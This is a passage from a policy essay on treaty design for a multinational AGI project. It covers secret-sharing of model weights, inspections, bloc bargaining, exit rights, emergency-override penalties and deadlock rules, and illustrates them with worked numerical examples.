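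Aarne and Petrie also give a condition for when a state would keep to an agreement on AI:

w × (1 − d) × f < 1

Here w is the value of winning an AI race, compared with a value of 1 for keeping the agreement. The chance that a race ends in catastrophe is d, and f is the state's chance of winning if it breaks the agreement first. With w = 1.5 and d = 0.1, the agreement is stable if f is below 0.74. An f that low is plausible for two rivals of similar strength, which is the case the model covers. A dominant state might think its chance of winning was 0.95, and would then break the agreement. To prevent this, physical safeguards would have to bring that chance below 0.74, or the state's leaders would have to believe that a race had about a 30 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

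### Dividing up the model

A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Forethought proposes encrypting the weights, if technically feasible, and dividing them among the founders so that at least two-thirds of the founders would have to act together to unlock them.

The method it suggests, Shamir's secret sharing, relies on geometry. Two points determine a straight line, but with only one you can't work out where the line crosses the vertical axis. Similarly, it takes six points to determine a curve of degree five. If the key is the point where that curve crosses the axis and each founder holds one other point on the curve, any six founders can recover the key, but five learn nothing about it.

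Splitting the encryption key among the founders protects a stored model well. But computers normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls those computers may be able to copy the weights. Once the founders had agreed to the first deployment, the United States might never need their shares of the key again.

Several methods could reduce this problem, but none is ready for a frontier model. Cryptography can let several parties run a model together without any of them seeing all the weights. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *From Models to Services* that this is still orders of magnitude slower than running a model normally, and that most tests have used small models. They also found that customers need the provider's cooperation to adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against it. If an American company ran the models, the partners would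 need its cooperation too.

Some chips have secure areas that keep data hidden even from the machine's owner. Ansari considers these areas better suited to checks on single chips than to training runs across thousands of chips. Their designers generally don't try to protect them from sophisticated physical attacks.

A faster method never brings the whole model together in one place. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, split a model so that each participant held only some of its layers. They then repeatedly scrambled the connections between the parts in ways that cancelled out, so the model worked as before but parts copied at different times no longer fitted together. Scrambling every 30 seconds made the model only 3 percent slower to run. Repairing a mismatched copy took at least 60 percent as much training data as training a new one from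 scratch.

Long and colleagues tested this on models with about a billion parameters or fewer, and assumed that no participant had more than a small share of the computers, whereas the United States would have half. A treaty could adapt the method by permanently keeping some of the model's layers outside the United States, but every answer would then depend on computers in several countries. The American contractor's staff would still know how they had trained the model, so they could train another if they had enough chips.

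### Bargaining as a bloc

The partners can raise K without new technology by agreeing to respond together. In the worked example, their cooperation is worth 60 to the dominant state, or 7.5 per partner if eight partners contribute equally.

| Partners that respond to an override | Override cost (K) | Years with an override |
|---|---|---|
| Only the one it harms | About 6 | 86% |
| Four | 17 | 58% |
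| All eight | 32 | 20% |

The United States might not object to a bloc. Forethought reports that the US generally preferred to negotiate Intelsat with the Europeans as a group, because this was faster than dealing with each country separately.

Keeping the bloc together is harder, since the United States could offer one partner extra chips to stay out of a dispute. The partners could reduce this risk by agreeing before they join on how they would respond. For example, the Netherlands and Japan might promise to delay shipments of chip-making equipment and materials if the United States cut off Canada's access to the models. Under the founders' test, only four partners would have to stay together to block a major decision.

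A bloc also bargains better if it has its own AI to fall back on. The Paris Peace Forum suggests that countries outside the two leading AI powers pool specialised data and share the early, general stage of training.

### Renegotiating before AGI

Forethought's draft sets a deadline for permanent terms, but the partners may be at their weakest by then. They would do better to renegotiate earlier, perhaps when the project's computing power reached an agreed level. The United States might accept this more easily than a promise to give up control after AGI, because it would still need its partners when the earlier renegotiation took place.

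The treaty should also settle what happens if the talks fail. The United States could stall if the old terms continued, but both sides would have a reason to reach a deal if the partners' duties to supply equipment and host computers ended. The partners could also fix some principles in advance. Intelsat's interim agreement did this by requiring that every party to the final agreement could help determine policy.

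### Inspectors inside the project

Inspection is the most readily available technical safeguard, and Ansari rates it as usable now. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network use, and reruns of declared work should be enough inside monitored buildings, with a shutdown as the last resort. Chips elsewhere are harder to monitor. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but linked only 15 percent of the total to a specific facility.

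The partners would also need to know who was using the chips. Ansari reports that software can distinguish AI training from other computing with 95 percent accuracy when the data centre cooperates. But this wouldn't show whether a model's user was an American intelligence agency or a Dutch hospital. Inspectors would need the project's own records of which version of a model each user had run.

The United States would worry about its secrets, although the four other Five Eyes countries already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information with it. The United States may have to accept some inspection to get any agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) points out that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on whether governments can check compliance.

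### Leaving with a share of the assets

A country that leaves the IMF gets its quota back, less anything it owes. But under Forethought's draft, a country that left the AGI project would have no right to a copy of the models, because the project would own them.

Suppose instead that members could leave after a proven breach, keep the chips on their soil, and take a copy of the current models. Their threat to leave would be more believable, because leaving would hurt them less. Their departure would also hurt the dominant state more. In the example where the value of cooperation falls to 10 after AGI, K is only 7. If the departing members took assets worth another 50 to the dominant state, K would return to 32.

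Chips alone probably wouldn't be worth that much by then. Exclusive control of the models might be, but for that reason the United States might refuse to grant the right. Some countries might also join only to get a copy and leave. If the United States had the same right, it could leave lawfully with half the chips and every model. The treaty would therefore have to limit the right to members harmed by a breach, and let somebody other than the United States decide whether a breach had occurred.

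Forethought suggests a milder version, in which each founder owns its own chips. If members leave, they have something to take with them, but copies of the models don't spread, so the United States would be more likely to accept this arrangement.

### Emergency powers with a price

Rosendorff and Milner's work on trade suggests that governments should sometimes allow departures from the rules in return for a moderate penalty. An AGI treaty could let the United States set aside a vote for 90 days if it declared an emergency to all the founders and paid them a fixed penalty. The partners might never get to use the clause themselves, so they would need the compensation.

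In the worked example, suppose an open use of the clause alarms partners less than a breach does, so it raises the chance that cooperation ends by 0.1 instead of 0.5. K is then 2 + 6 plus the penalty, which goes to the weak member.

| Arrangement | Override cost (K) | Years with an override | Dominant state's yearly average | Weak member's yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | 32 | 20% | 5.8 | 4 |
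| Clause with a penalty of 16 | 24 | 40% | 8.2 | 4.4 |
| Clause with a penalty of 24 | 32 | 20% | 5.8 | 8.8 |

With a penalty of 16, both sides do better than they would without a clause, even though overrides are twice as common. Without a clause, the dominant state is restrained mainly by the risk of losing cooperation, a loss that benefits nobody. The clause turns most of the cost of an override into a payment to the weak member. The United States would also have more reason to join, because it would have a lawful way to act in a crisis.

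The penalty would still restrain the United States after AGI if the partners could be sure of collecting it. If the value of cooperation fell to 10, K would be 19 with a penalty of 16 and 7 without one. But the United States might refuse to pay by then, so it would have to deposit the penalty in advance, perhaps as equity or as computing time in allied data centres.

The clause also needs a clear definition of an emergency, because the United States could treat almost any decision about AGI as a matter of national security. A penalty that rose with each use would discourage the United States from invoking the clause so broadly. The clause shouldn't cover actions that can't be undone when the 90 days end, such as copying the weights.

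### Delay, leaks and deadlock

Forethought worries that an international project would be more bureaucratic than an American one and might fall behind its competitors. But the United States could still make most decisions alone, and founding such a project needn't take long. Intelsat's interim agreements came two years after the American law that authorised the system, even though there had been no earlier talks with other countries. Some delay is also intended, because Forethought wants the project to have enough of a lead to pause for a few months when AI begins to improve very quickly. Safeguards inside chips, however, may arrive too late. The project could start with inspectors and divided sites and add the chip safeguards later.

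Sharing a project among nine countries also means more people and buildings to protect from spies. But a private company may not be able to protect its models alone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report that found it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing weights without government help. Dividing the weights would make theft harder for outsiders as well as members. A right to leave with a copy of the weights would make it easier, which is a strong reason to prefer a right to keep chips.

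Deadlock is a danger because four founders could block a model's release while a rival caught up. Intelsat dealt with deadlock by lowering the number of votes needed for some decisions after 60 days, but Forethought's draft for AGI has no such rule. At the current pace of AI progress, 60 days is a little over half the time METR's time horizons take to double, so a similar rule would limit the damage from a deadlock and still give the partners time to publicise their objections. The rule shouldn't apply to the models' basic goals or to treaty amendments, because the United States could get its way on both by waiting 60 days.
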